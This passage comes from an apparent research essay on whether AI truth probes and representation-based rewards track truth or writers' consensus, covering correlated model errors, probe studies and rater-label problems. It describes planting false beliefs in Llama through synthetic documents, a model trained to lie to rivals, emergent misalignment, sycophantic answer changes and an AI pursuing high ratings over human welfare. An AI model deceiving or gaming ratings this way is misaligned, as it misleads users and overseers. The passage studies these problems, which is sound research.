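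Mathematics provides a cleaner case, because logic alone can show that a shared assumption is wrong. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a set of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ combinations to try. Computer scientists had found methods faster than trying them all, but these still took exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm needs at least about $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. Researchers had used it for decades to argue that other problems were hard too.

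On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis found by its AI, with a proof that the program Lean had checked step by step. Lance Fortnow described it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose central algorithm an internal Claude model had found on October 16 without human input. The exponent in that algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$. The result also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis, and many results that assumed either version lost their support. The larger question of whether P equals NP remains open.

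Not everyone had stated the hypothesis as fact, and careful authors had always called it an assumption. But most papers that mentioned it built on it, and a model summarising their views would have rated it probably true. Polling every complexity theorist would have given the same result. A proof overturned it, starting from the definition of 3-SAT and the ordinary rules of mathematics, which had been in textbooks all along.

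The effect of a representation reward depends on when the developer reads the model's internal state. A probe applied to the sentence "3-SAT requires exponential time" in early 2026 would most likely have returned the experts' opinion. Models later refuted the sentence by working on the problem at length, and a checker that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion confirmed the result. Training text doesn't limit what a model can find out, but a reward based on what the model already represents would have favoured the mistaken answer until someone worked the problem out.

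Few subjects allow this kind of checking. In other subjects, people can often explain away conflicting evidence, as astronomers did with the extra planet. Krestnikov's networks could also account for conflicts that followed a simple rule.

### When nothing in the text reveals the mistake

If two medicines interact and nobody has recorded a case, no method of reading the existing text will reveal the interaction. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that their rule has the same limit. Someone has to run a trial or look at patients to find the interaction, and the results then become part of the text.

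It isn't clear what the equivalent of a trial would be for moral mistakes. The philosopher Evan Williams argued in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that our society is probably committing serious, large-scale wrongs that it doesn't recognise. One of Williams's arguments is an induction from past societies, which kept slaves, persecuted religious minorities and treated women as property. Many of the people who did these things sincerely thought they were acting rightly, so it would be surprising if our society were the first to get everything important right.

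Williams's other argument is that a society can go badly wrong in many separate ways. It can be mistaken about whose interests count, what is good for them, what people owe one another, and which problems are most urgent. If there are 20 such questions and a society has an independent 95% chance of being right about each, its chance of getting all 20 right is only $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The argument weakens if errors tend to occur together. In the extreme case, where a society is either right about everything or wrong about everything, the chance of at least one serious error is only 5%. But moral questions seem distinct enough that the true figure should be well above 5%.

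Some moral errors resemble the cases discussed earlier. Abolitionists and former slaves wrote against slavery while it was legal, and Americans who defended it also praised a declaration that all men are created equal. A model could have learned from the dissenters or noticed the contradiction. Other dissent was not published at the time, such as the defence of homosexuality that Jeremy Bentham wrote around 1785. Skill selection and the surprisingly popular rule both work only if the people who know better speak, and a society can punish them for it. The victims of a wrong may also be unable to write. Animals can't, and many enslaved people couldn't because their owners forbade them to learn.

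Even if a model represented a moral truth that its writers had missed, researchers would have no answer key to check it against. Krestnikov could compute the right solution to an equation, and Lin and colleagues could cite a reliable source for the facts about knuckles, but anyone who labels moral claims today belongs to the society whose errors are in question. Researchers can score a model trained on old text against present-day views, but that assumes present-day views are correct, and they have no later views against which to score a model trained on today's text. Philosophers also disagree about whether moral questions have true answers independent of what people would endorse after reflection. If they don't, a shared moral error would be a failure to reflect well enough, and the people labeling the claims might share that failure.

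### Asking several models

Errors also often overlap when a developer consults several models from different companies, as Kohli found with AI judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

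This kind of agreement affects AI judges. Suppose a model gets 30 out of 100 questions wrong, and the judge would give the same wrong answer on 12 of them. If the judge relies on its own answers, it will mark those 12 as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions. The best single model was right on 90.5%, but a developer without an answer key wouldn't know which model was best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The paper takes this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but if each question had four options, 15 independent random guessers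 would include a correct answer 98.7% of the time.

Several of these measurements probably overstate how many misconceptions the models share. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people who had never read the same books would choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessers. Some of the answer keys also contain errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong according to the key, and traced some of their agreement to flaws in the test. Faulty keys might also help explain why more accurate models share more errors, since mistakes in the key account for a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors.

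Forecasters' errors can be correlated even when they share no false beliefs, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome. For example, three forecasters who correctly gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events that had since been settled, and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula for panels, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.78 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, but that correlation includes the effect of the shared outcome as well as any shared mistakes.

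Better evidence comes from problems where a model has to produce the answer itself, because two models are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number by chance. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models failed a problem from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science questions that a panel of four models got wrong, and judged four of them to be real shared errors. In one, all four models set up a problem about an accelerating rotation in the same way and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. In another, they gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram, which reflects a shared convention more than a mistake about chemistry.

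Shared text is one obvious cause of such agreement, but there are others. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35. The researchers attribute this to similar built-in tendencies. The models might, for example, have favoured a letter that appeared in the string. Such tendencies can make models agree even when none has learned anything false, so a developer can't tell from agreement alone how much of an error came from the writers.

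Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest training models on separate bodies of text to make their errors more independent. That could expose a mistake confined to one body of text, such as one country's legal writing or one period's medical writing, but it would not expose a mistake that writers everywhere make.

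## What a model's internal truth signal follows

A probe reads a model's internal activity directly, and on simple facts it can separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly. It's less clear what the signal it reads is following. "Paris is the capital of France" would score highly whether the signal followed truth, what most writers accept, or what a particular group accepts, such as geography teachers. The two medicines whose harmful interaction nobody has discovered are a more useful test. A signal that follows truth should give "safe together" a low score, while one that follows the majority of writers should give it a high score.

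Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how far a probe can go wrong when two possible meanings agree on every example used to fit it. In a simple game, a model had to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted on those conversations could be reading either. Jayabahu fitted such a probe on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to rivals, then tested it on conversations with rivals. Its AUC was 0.006. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 0.006 is almost perfectly backwards.)

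A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the true bit could still be read from the model. This probe also had about twice as many examples as the first, but no number of extra conversations with allies could have shown which of the two meanings the first probe was reading.

Truth and expert opinion are hard to separate because researchers take their labels from databases, encyclopedias and textbooks, so the statements they label true are also the ones that well-informed writers accept. Researchers can use popular misconceptions to test whether a model's internal signal follows truth or popularity, but nobody can label a mistake that every expert is still making, so evidence about such mistakes has to be indirect.

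### Why predicting text could produce a truth signal

Pretraining data doesn't label statements as true or false, so it's not obvious why a model would form a truth signal. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one forms because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

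They tested this in a tiny artificial language. Each training example has four symbols, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, which stand for a subject, its attribute, a second subject, and that subject's attribute. In English, an example might be "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise the generator picks both at random from a large set $\mathcal{A}$.

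By the time the network has to predict $y'$, it has already seen the first pair. A network that ignores that pair does best by giving the correct attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and spreading the rest over the whole set. For a large set, its average penalty is

$$-\rho\log\rho + (1-\rho)\left[\log|\mathcal{A}| - \log(1-\rho)\right]$$

A network that uses the first pair to recognise whether the example is truthful pays nothing on the truthful examples and $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ on the random ones, for an average of $(1-\rho)\log|\mathcal{A}|$. With logarithms to base 2, the difference is

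$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per example. Tracking truthfulness therefore saves a full bit when half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Most of the experiments used the 99% figure. Training had two phases. A one-layer network first memorised the correct attributes of 512 subjects, within 1,000 training steps. It then predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even when the first pair was false. A probe could separate true from false examples only after about 7,500 steps, or nearly a million examples. At about the same time, the network became less certain of the memorised attribute after a false first pair. The signal took longer to appear when false examples were rarer, and in these networks it never appeared when there were none.

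The truth signal develops after memorisation because it depends on what the network has memorised. The network compares the attribute in the text with the one it has stored for that subject. When they match, their contributions largely cancel, leaving an internal state with a smaller magnitude. A later step rescales every internal state to the same magnitude, which amplifies what is left and makes the next prediction more confident.

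In this setup, "true" means "matches the attribute that appeared most often with this subject in training", as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. An error shared across the training text would therefore be encoded as true. For example, if most of the examples paired a drug combination with "safe", the network would store "safe" and treat a rare, accurate warning as false.

The surrounding text might sometimes correct this. If a health myth is popular mainly on pages full of other mistakes, a model could predict those pages better by treating the myth as a sign of an unreliable writer. The experiment doesn't test this possibility, because its false attributes were random and none was the most common one for its subject. The surrounding text also wouldn't help with a mistake in good textbooks, because the mistake appears among thousands of correct statements.

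There is little direct evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled 71,274 events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.09% were certainly false. If these events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both have that label 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was about twice that, at 0.090%. However, these labels indicate whether a text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a minister did not resign contains a "false" event but no false statement. The measurement therefore shows that events described as not happening tend to cluster, but it doesn't show that falsehoods do.

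A test on a full-size model supports the hypothesis better. Llama 3 8B gave the correct ending of a sentence about 4.6 times less probability when the sentence followed two false statements instead of two true ones. Shifting the model's internal state toward the "true" side raised the probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues say their mechanism is probably not the only way a truth signal can arise.

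### Beliefs that writers later abandoned

If the signal follows the text, it matters when the text was written, because accepted beliefs change. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, wrote that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether, an idea modern physicists reject. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether a truth probe responds to what people of another era believed. Ten of its 15 personas were real people, such as Darwin, Machiavelli and Marie Curie, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, an AI model wrote 120 false claims that the person would have accepted and 120 false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. A probe that followed present-day truth should give both sets low scores.

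In one comparison on Llama 3.3 70B, falsehoods that were accepted in the past had an average score of −1.10, and rejected falsehoods averaged −0.97. Claims that were accepted then and are still true averaged +0.41.

Models then played the personas, some from instructions alone and others after fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. The fine-tuned Llama presented itself as the persona 98% of the time, but its internal signal hardly moved. On a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones, the signal for the accepted falsehoods rose by 0.05 on Llama and 0.04 on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. When challenged, the fine-tuned Llama stood by these claims only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims that are still true.

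Role-play lowered the scores of most kinds of statement, but lowered those of the accepted falsehoods least. Part of this gap may have little to do with the persona, since giving Llama a series of unrelated encyclopedia facts produced a smaller version of it.

Deeper training moved the signal further. A method designed to instil a character raised the scores of accepted falsehoods by 0.12 on Llama. The largest shift came from training on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, which makes a model behave badly in general (emergent misalignment). The scores of claims that deny historical atrocities or praise their perpetrators rose by 0.28.

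The models also carried information about what each persona would endorse. A second probe, fitted to tell the accepted falsehoods from the rejected ones, was right 95.2% of the time. To compare it with the truth probe, Sturgeon and colleagues measured the angle between the two probes' lists of weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$:

$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\|w_1\|\,\|w_2\|}$$

The cosine similarity between the truth probe and the endorsement probe was −0.003, on a scale where 1 means two probes point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. That is no further from zero than one would expect for two random directions. Moving an internal state along the endorsement direction would therefore barely change the truth probe's score.

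The angle alone is weaker evidence than it looks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that the angle explains only 56% of the variation in how well a probe fitted on one kind of statement works on another. Internal states barely vary along most directions, so two probes can differ in thousands of ways without affecting their scores. A version of the measure that gives more weight to the directions along which the data vary explained 98%. The similar scores of the two sets of falsehoods are better evidence that truth and endorsement are separate, because those scores don't depend on the angle.

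The truth signal evidently doesn't follow whatever some group once believed. But later writers rejected every belief in the study. Modern books describe the ether, for example, as an abandoned theory. The truth and the present-day consensus therefore agree about all of these claims, and a signal that followed either would give the same results. Probing a model trained only on text from before 1913 would be more informative. If the probe scored the ether as real, the signal would be following the text.

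### Planting a false belief

Researchers can also create a shared mistake on purpose. The closest experiment is *Believe It or Not* (2025), by Slocum, Minder and colleagues. They planted 24 false claims, usually one per model, including the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they started with a detailed description of a world in which it was true, covering its background and consequences. A language model then wrote and revised 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, totaling about 20 million tokens (word fragments). The researchers mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text, much as in pretraining.

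They then fitted an ordinary truth probe on general-knowledge questions unrelated to the planted claims. They counted a claim as successfully planted only if the probe classified it as true and the correct alternative as false. Most claims passed, but some of the most blatant ones failed. A persuasive prompt had a similar effect on this probe without any training, although the model then gave up the claim much more easily when challenged. Sturgeon and colleagues' role-play prompts had far less effect, perhaps because they asked the model to play a character, while the persuasive prompts presented the claim as fact.

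Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether any direction in the model's internal state could separate planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and included another 20 facts that they had not planted. They fitted a probe on 59 of these 60 facts, labelling the planted falsehoods among them as false, and tested it on the one left out.

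| Kind of planted claim | Example | Ordinary probe | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually read it as true | Missed all of them |
| Plausible earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually read it as true | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually read it as true | Detected them |
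| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often read it as false | Detected them |

A developer could not build the stricter probe for a real shared mistake, because it needs a supply of similar mistakes that someone has already labelled false. The probe may also have relied on quirks of the invented documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Slocum and colleagues caution that a model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a planted claim just because a probe can pick it out.

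Claims were easier to instil when the original model already gave them a higher probability. That probability explained about 60% of the variation in most of the results. The inverse cube law conflicts with most of the physics in the original training text, and the model treated it inconsistently, using it to solve problems but identifying it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. In Krestnikov's algebra experiments, a consistent falsehood was also harder to learn when the text contained facts that conflicted with it.

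Most claims took hold with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and they took hold better when the documents were more consistent and stated the claim more directly. Changing the documents' apparent sources from invented people and institutions to famous ones, or removing them, had no clear effect, though replacing technical language with everyday language weakened some results. This is some evidence against the hope that models give extra weight to credible writers. But the invented documents all agreed with one another, so the experiment didn't test whether models favor the more credible side of a dispute.

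With the total held at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document barely changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model apply the claim more often in tasks that never mentioned it. Variety should have the same effect with a real shared error, which would appear in leaflets, textbooks, news reports and forum posts.

A real error shared across training text would probably take hold more easily than most of these planted claims, because the new documents usually had to override a correct answer in the original training text. If every leaflet and textbook wrongly says that two medicines are safe together, there is no correct answer to override. The claims about events after the training data end are the closest match. No earlier text contradicted them, and even the stricter probe missed them all. The match isn't exact, because many of these claims seemed plausible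 to the model from the start. Planting a claim through short, concentrated training may also work differently from spreading it through pretraining.

### Plausibility and familiar wording

Since plausible falsehoods were the hardest to detect, truth probes may simply be reading plausibility. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, looked for a related weakness by changing the wording of true and false statements. They added typos, translated the statements into French or Spanish, or rearranged them to sound like Yoda, the *Star Wars* character. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is higher for text that the model finds harder to predict:

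$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1, \ldots, u_{i-1})\right)$$

On simple statements in their original wording, probes of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as the wording became less familiar, in all four model families and on every set of questions. It also fell on questions that the model had answered correctly in their usual form.

Haller and colleagues fitted new probes on each version, so the drop means that truth had become harder to read from the model's internal state, not that old probes failed on new wording. The signal may still reflect more than familiarity, because if a model can't understand a garbled sentence, its internal state is unlikely to show whether the sentence is true.

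A more direct check is to fit probes on text that makes no factual claims, labelled only by whether the model finds a continuation likely, and then test them on true and false statements. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) did this and found that a new kind of probe transferred better than the usual kind. The paper treats this as evidence that the new probe captures truthfulness, but the result could equally mean that truth probes partly detect how likely the model finds the text.

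The historical claims are evidence against the idea that the signal follows plausibility alone. Many of them are plausible-sounding errors that educated people once wrote down as fact, yet they scored about as low as falsehoods those people would have rejected.

Ying and colleagues found that context also matters. When they told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, so that false statements became the expected ones, probes fitted on ordinary facts did little better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55. The probes did about as badly at detecting when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

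Ying and colleagues argue that such failures show only that a probe has missed a more general signal. A probe fitted on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. A single probe fitted on all five plus the two difficult cases worked well on all seven. They conclude that models contain both general truth directions and narrower ones.

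This is a good answer to the claim that no general truth direction exists, but it doesn't make that direction easy to find. The successful probe needed labelled examples of situations where ordinary probes fail, and no one has such examples for shared mistakes. The model also may not rely on the general direction when it answers. Shifting its internal state along the narrower directions raised its confidence in correct answers, while shifting it along the general one slightly reduced performance.

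A probe fitted on facts about the world also separated "true" statements about fiction from false ones about the same stories. One of the "true" statements was that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor, which is true only because Tolkien wrote it. We would expect this result if the general signal follows agreement with the relevant text. The result doesn't prove it, because a model could represent facts about the world and facts about a story similarly while still distinguishing between them.

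### The model's judgement at that moment

Another objection is that probes read the model's own assessment of a statement, which can be wrong even when the model has learned the facts needed to correct it. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) asked models, for example, to name a politician born in New York City, and one wrong answer was Hillary Clinton. They kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately, for example, where Clinton was born. They then had the model continue from its wrong answer. The three main models took the answer back between 1.5% and 26% of the time.

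Yang and Jia fitted truth probes on ordinary quiz questions and applied them to these answers. The probes predicted whether a model would retract an answer much better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. Shifting the internal state toward "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones, and shifting it toward "correct" almost eliminated retractions. The signal therefore affects what the model does next, but when the model answers, the signal can conflict with facts that the model states correctly elsewhere.

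A reward read from the model's internal signal at that moment could reinforce a mistake that neither the raters nor the writers had made. Such a mistake is easier to fix than a shared error, because the correct information is somewhere in the model. When Yang and Jia trained models to retract wrong answers, the signal came to match correctness more closely on similar questions. A developer could also ask the model about the person's birthplace separately and check whether the answers agree.

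### The labeller's choices

The people who label a probe's training examples also influence what it detects. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that these labels record what people know about the world, which may differ from what the model has learned. For example, people can check an atlas to see whether the city of Bissau is in Congo, but a model whose training text never mentioned Bissau has no basis for an answer. A probe that allows only "true" and "false" still labels the statement as one or the other.

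To test this, they wrote statements about invented places, drugs and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They gave these, along with ordinary true and false statements, to 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Standard probes often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false, even with a procedure that allowed them to give no classification. The probes also worked less well on subjects other than the ones used to fit them.

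To address this problem, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad fit separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", and use every word of a statement instead of only the last. Their method transferred better to new subjects. They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a low truth score doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents a statement as false. Methods that look for a truth signal without labels avoid the labeller's mistakes, but researchers still have to determine which signal these methods have found.

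A "neither" category could stop a reward from treating a model's ignorance as knowledge, as when a chatbot invents the dose of a drug that its training text never mentions. It would do little about the two medicines if every textbook calls them safe together, because the training text mentions them often and always agrees.

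## Picking out the right internal concept with fallible labels

A model trained on human writing has probably learned a lot about which answers are correct and which ones people approve of. It may represent the claim that the two medicines are safe together as false, because the leaflets warn against the combination, and also as likely to win approval, because it sounds fluent and reassuring. A developer who wants to reward correctness has to find the model's concept of correctness, usually by fitting a probe to labelled examples. If the labels come from raters, they contain the raters' mistakes, and the model's concept of approval may fit them better than its concept of correctness does.

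### Correctness and approval

Suppose raters label each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and 10% of the labels differ from the verdict most raters would give because individual raters made mistakes. If the majority verdict is always correct, the concepts "correct verdict" and "majority verdict" predict the same label for every answer. Both disagree with the same 10% of the labels, so collecting more labels can't distinguish them.

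Now suppose most raters make the same mistake on 5% of the answers. The approval concept still disagrees with 10% of the labels. The correctness concept disagrees with 10% of the labels on most answers but with 90% of them where the raters share a mistake, so its overall error rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.14$$

The function $H$, which measured the saving in Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial language, also converts a concept's error rate into the average number of bits needed to record a label given the concept's prediction. This gives 0.584 bits per label for correctness and 0.469 for approval. Over 1,000 labels the difference is about 115 bits, so the recorded labels are about $2^{115}$ times as probable under the approval concept as under correctness. A gap of four percentage points in accuracy is then overwhelming evidence for the wrong concept. Item 20's claim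 about predictable errors therefore applies to probes as well as to reward models.

About nine-tenths of that evidence comes from the 50 answers on which the two concepts differ. If careful checkers relabelled those 50, the labels would favour correctness about as strongly as they now favour the other concept. Those answers are hard to find because raters agree on them as much as on any others.

### Few labels and simple concepts

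Learning methods favour some patterns over others before training on any labels. We can model this as a preference for patterns that take fewer bits to describe, given what the model has already learned. If approval takes 50 more bits to describe than correctness, the method favours correctness for about the first 430 labels. Approval might take more bits because describing it requires a concept of correctness plus an account of when raters go wrong. But a model trained on millions of product reviews may already have a compact representation of what sounds convincing, and then correctness might have no initial advantage.

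The labels also have to rule out concepts unrelated to correctness or approval. Choosing among a million equally simple concepts takes about 20 bits. Correctness beats random guessing by $1 - 0.584 = 0.416$ bits per label, so about 48 labels are enough on average. If correctness has a 20-bit head start over approval, approval overtakes it after about 174 labels. A developer who stopped between those two counts would get the right concept. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

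| Labels with an individual slip | Answers with a shared mistake | Labels needed to identify correctness | Labels after which approval overtakes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 48 | 174 |
| 30% | 5% | 209 | 866 |
| 10% | 20% | 115 | 56 |

More random error slows both steps by a similar factor, so the useful range moves to higher label counts without getting much wider in proportion. When raters share mistakes on a fifth of the answers, the learner comes to favour approval over correctness before it has enough labels to identify correctness, so no number of labels works. These results are averages for an idealised learner that compares whole concepts. In practice, nobody knows when to stop collecting labels because the size of the head start is unknown.

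### Natural concepts

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* gives a reason to expect the right concept to have an early advantage, since predictive networks often form simple markers for concepts such as "tree". A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest perfectly without such a marker, but real networks can't hold that much detail. The exact position of a molecule in a tree has no detectable effect across a field, because random motion in the air between masks it. Wentworth calls a concept natural if it keeps only the information that still matters far away, and expects many different systems to learn natural concepts because these concepts depend more on the world than on the learner.

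Wentworth calls a marker for human values a proxy for a proxy, because the labels stand in for human values and the model's concept of human values stands in for the labels. In the calculation above, whether this can work with any amount of labelling depends mainly on the size of the head start and how many mistakes the raters share.

One review of *Alignment By Default* illustrates the head start with a stranger who shares no language with you and points at two power outlets. You would conclude that the stranger means power outlets, although "places to keep a screwdriver away from" fits just as well. Another review puts the argument in terms of learning theory. A model can learn from plentiful unlabelled data, and a concept that is short to describe given what the model has learned takes fewer labels to pick out. The reviewer adds that the developer still needs some labels and an assumption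 about how they relate to human values.

The most damaging reply is that a model that predicts people well should also represent what people say about values, and probably what several different groups say. Labels that record what people say will match one of these concepts better than they match the values themselves, and the more such concepts there are, the more likely one is to fit closely. Wentworth agreed, and gave this as the main reason for expecting that training on feedback would probably fail to pick out the model's concept of values.

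It's also unclear which concept the marker would represent. The reviewer with the power outlets distinguishes two possibilities. One is the values an ideal philosopher would reach after long reflection, which the reviewer could not recognise from ten examples. The other is "human values" as people use the phrase, which is full of contradictions. An AI that maximised human values as the average YouTube video presents them might produce mostly displays of virtue. Wentworth later said that many readers had missed the distinction between values themselves and the things people care about, such as trees and other people. Wentworth thinks those things are very likely natural concepts, but is much less confident about values, which vary more between cultures. The argument is therefore stronger for factual concepts. For example, whether two medicines interact affects patients, hospital records and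 prescribing software, regardless of anyone's opinion.

By the time of *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth expected strong training on ratings to produce an AI that pursues its own concept of the rating process. The AI would also have a reasonable concept of human happiness, but whenever the two differ during training, pursuing high ratings earns more reward. Tyre wondered whether a trillion examples of happy situations would be enough to identify the concept of happiness. Wentworth thought the AI would form that concept without any labelled examples, and that the problem was getting training to use it. If the examples come from fallible raters, a trillion of them also make the rating process easier to identify.

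Tyre's better suggestion was that early in training, a model may not yet represent the raters in any detail, so training might give it simpler aims, such as not hurting people, which could persist. The argument for using few labels is similar. Wentworth replied that such habits would matter less the more an AI's behaviour came from general planning, and that AI systems may rely on habit less than humans do. Tyre pointed to GPT-4 as a fairly general system that might be mostly a collection of habits, and they did not settle the question.

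### Preferences and errors fit the same behaviour

"Correct" has a definite meaning for a claim about medicines, but when raters judge how good an answer is, the developer also has to work out what the raters wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences.

They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The person's complete behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$. An observer sees $\pi$ and wants to know $R$.

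A rater who regularly approves confident wrong answers may want accurate answers and mistake confidence for accuracy. The rater may instead want confident answers and be making no mistake. Or the rater may want inaccurate answers but be very bad at choosing them, which would explain why most of the approved answers are accurate. All three explanations fit the same ratings. In general, any reward function $R$ fits any behaviour $\pi$, because there is always a planner that ignores $R$ and outputs $\pi$. More observation doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

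Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and find that the preference doesn't help here. Several absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be, because each consists of the behaviour itself plus a brief instruction:

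- The person values nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person values exactly what they do in each situation, and does it perfectly.
- The person values the opposite of everything they do, and always makes the worst choice.

Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image of nearly the same length. If the planner $-p$ treats every reward as its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$, then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

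A preference for simplicity therefore can't even show whether a person likes something or dislikes it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the explanation would have to include that difference. The results about length also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is short.

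To separate preferences from errors, a developer needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that observation alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One common assumption is that people usually choose what they value more and that their slips are random. A developer who uses the Bradley–Terry model makes this assumption, and so treats a mistake that most raters share as something they want. A developer could instead assume that a rater's verdict after a week in a library reflects what the rater wants better than a verdict after two minutes does, and count the difference between the two as error. Lang and Forré's method relies on the assumption that evaluators judge correctly given what they believe they saw.

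People constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share some of these assumptions. This may give pretraining an advantage over ratings, though the theorem still applies because writing is also behaviour. Novels, memoirs and advice columns contain many statements that somebody wanted one thing and mistakenly did another. A model that learns to predict such statements could learn the assumptions behind them. A developer who used the model's concept of what a person wanted would then adopt the writers' assumptions, including any mistake about human motives that most of them make.

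### Labels from the model itself

Another approach uses no human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels the examples itself. ICM uses the probabilities the model gives to words instead of a probe, but it relies on the same assumption that pretraining has already produced the right concept.

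ICM looks for labels that are easy to predict from one another. Let $x_i$ be an example, such as a question with a proposed answer, let $y_i$ be its label, "true" or "false", and let $D$ be the whole labelled set. The score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)) - I(D)$$

To calculate the sum, the model predicts each label from all the other labelled examples. The sum is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea that the model recognises. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to a maths problem that are both labelled "true", and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I(D)$. Without $I(D)$, the search can settle on giving every example the same label, which makes the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

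Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, favouring unlabelled ones that have a logical connection to examples already in the set. The search can also return to an example it has already labelled.
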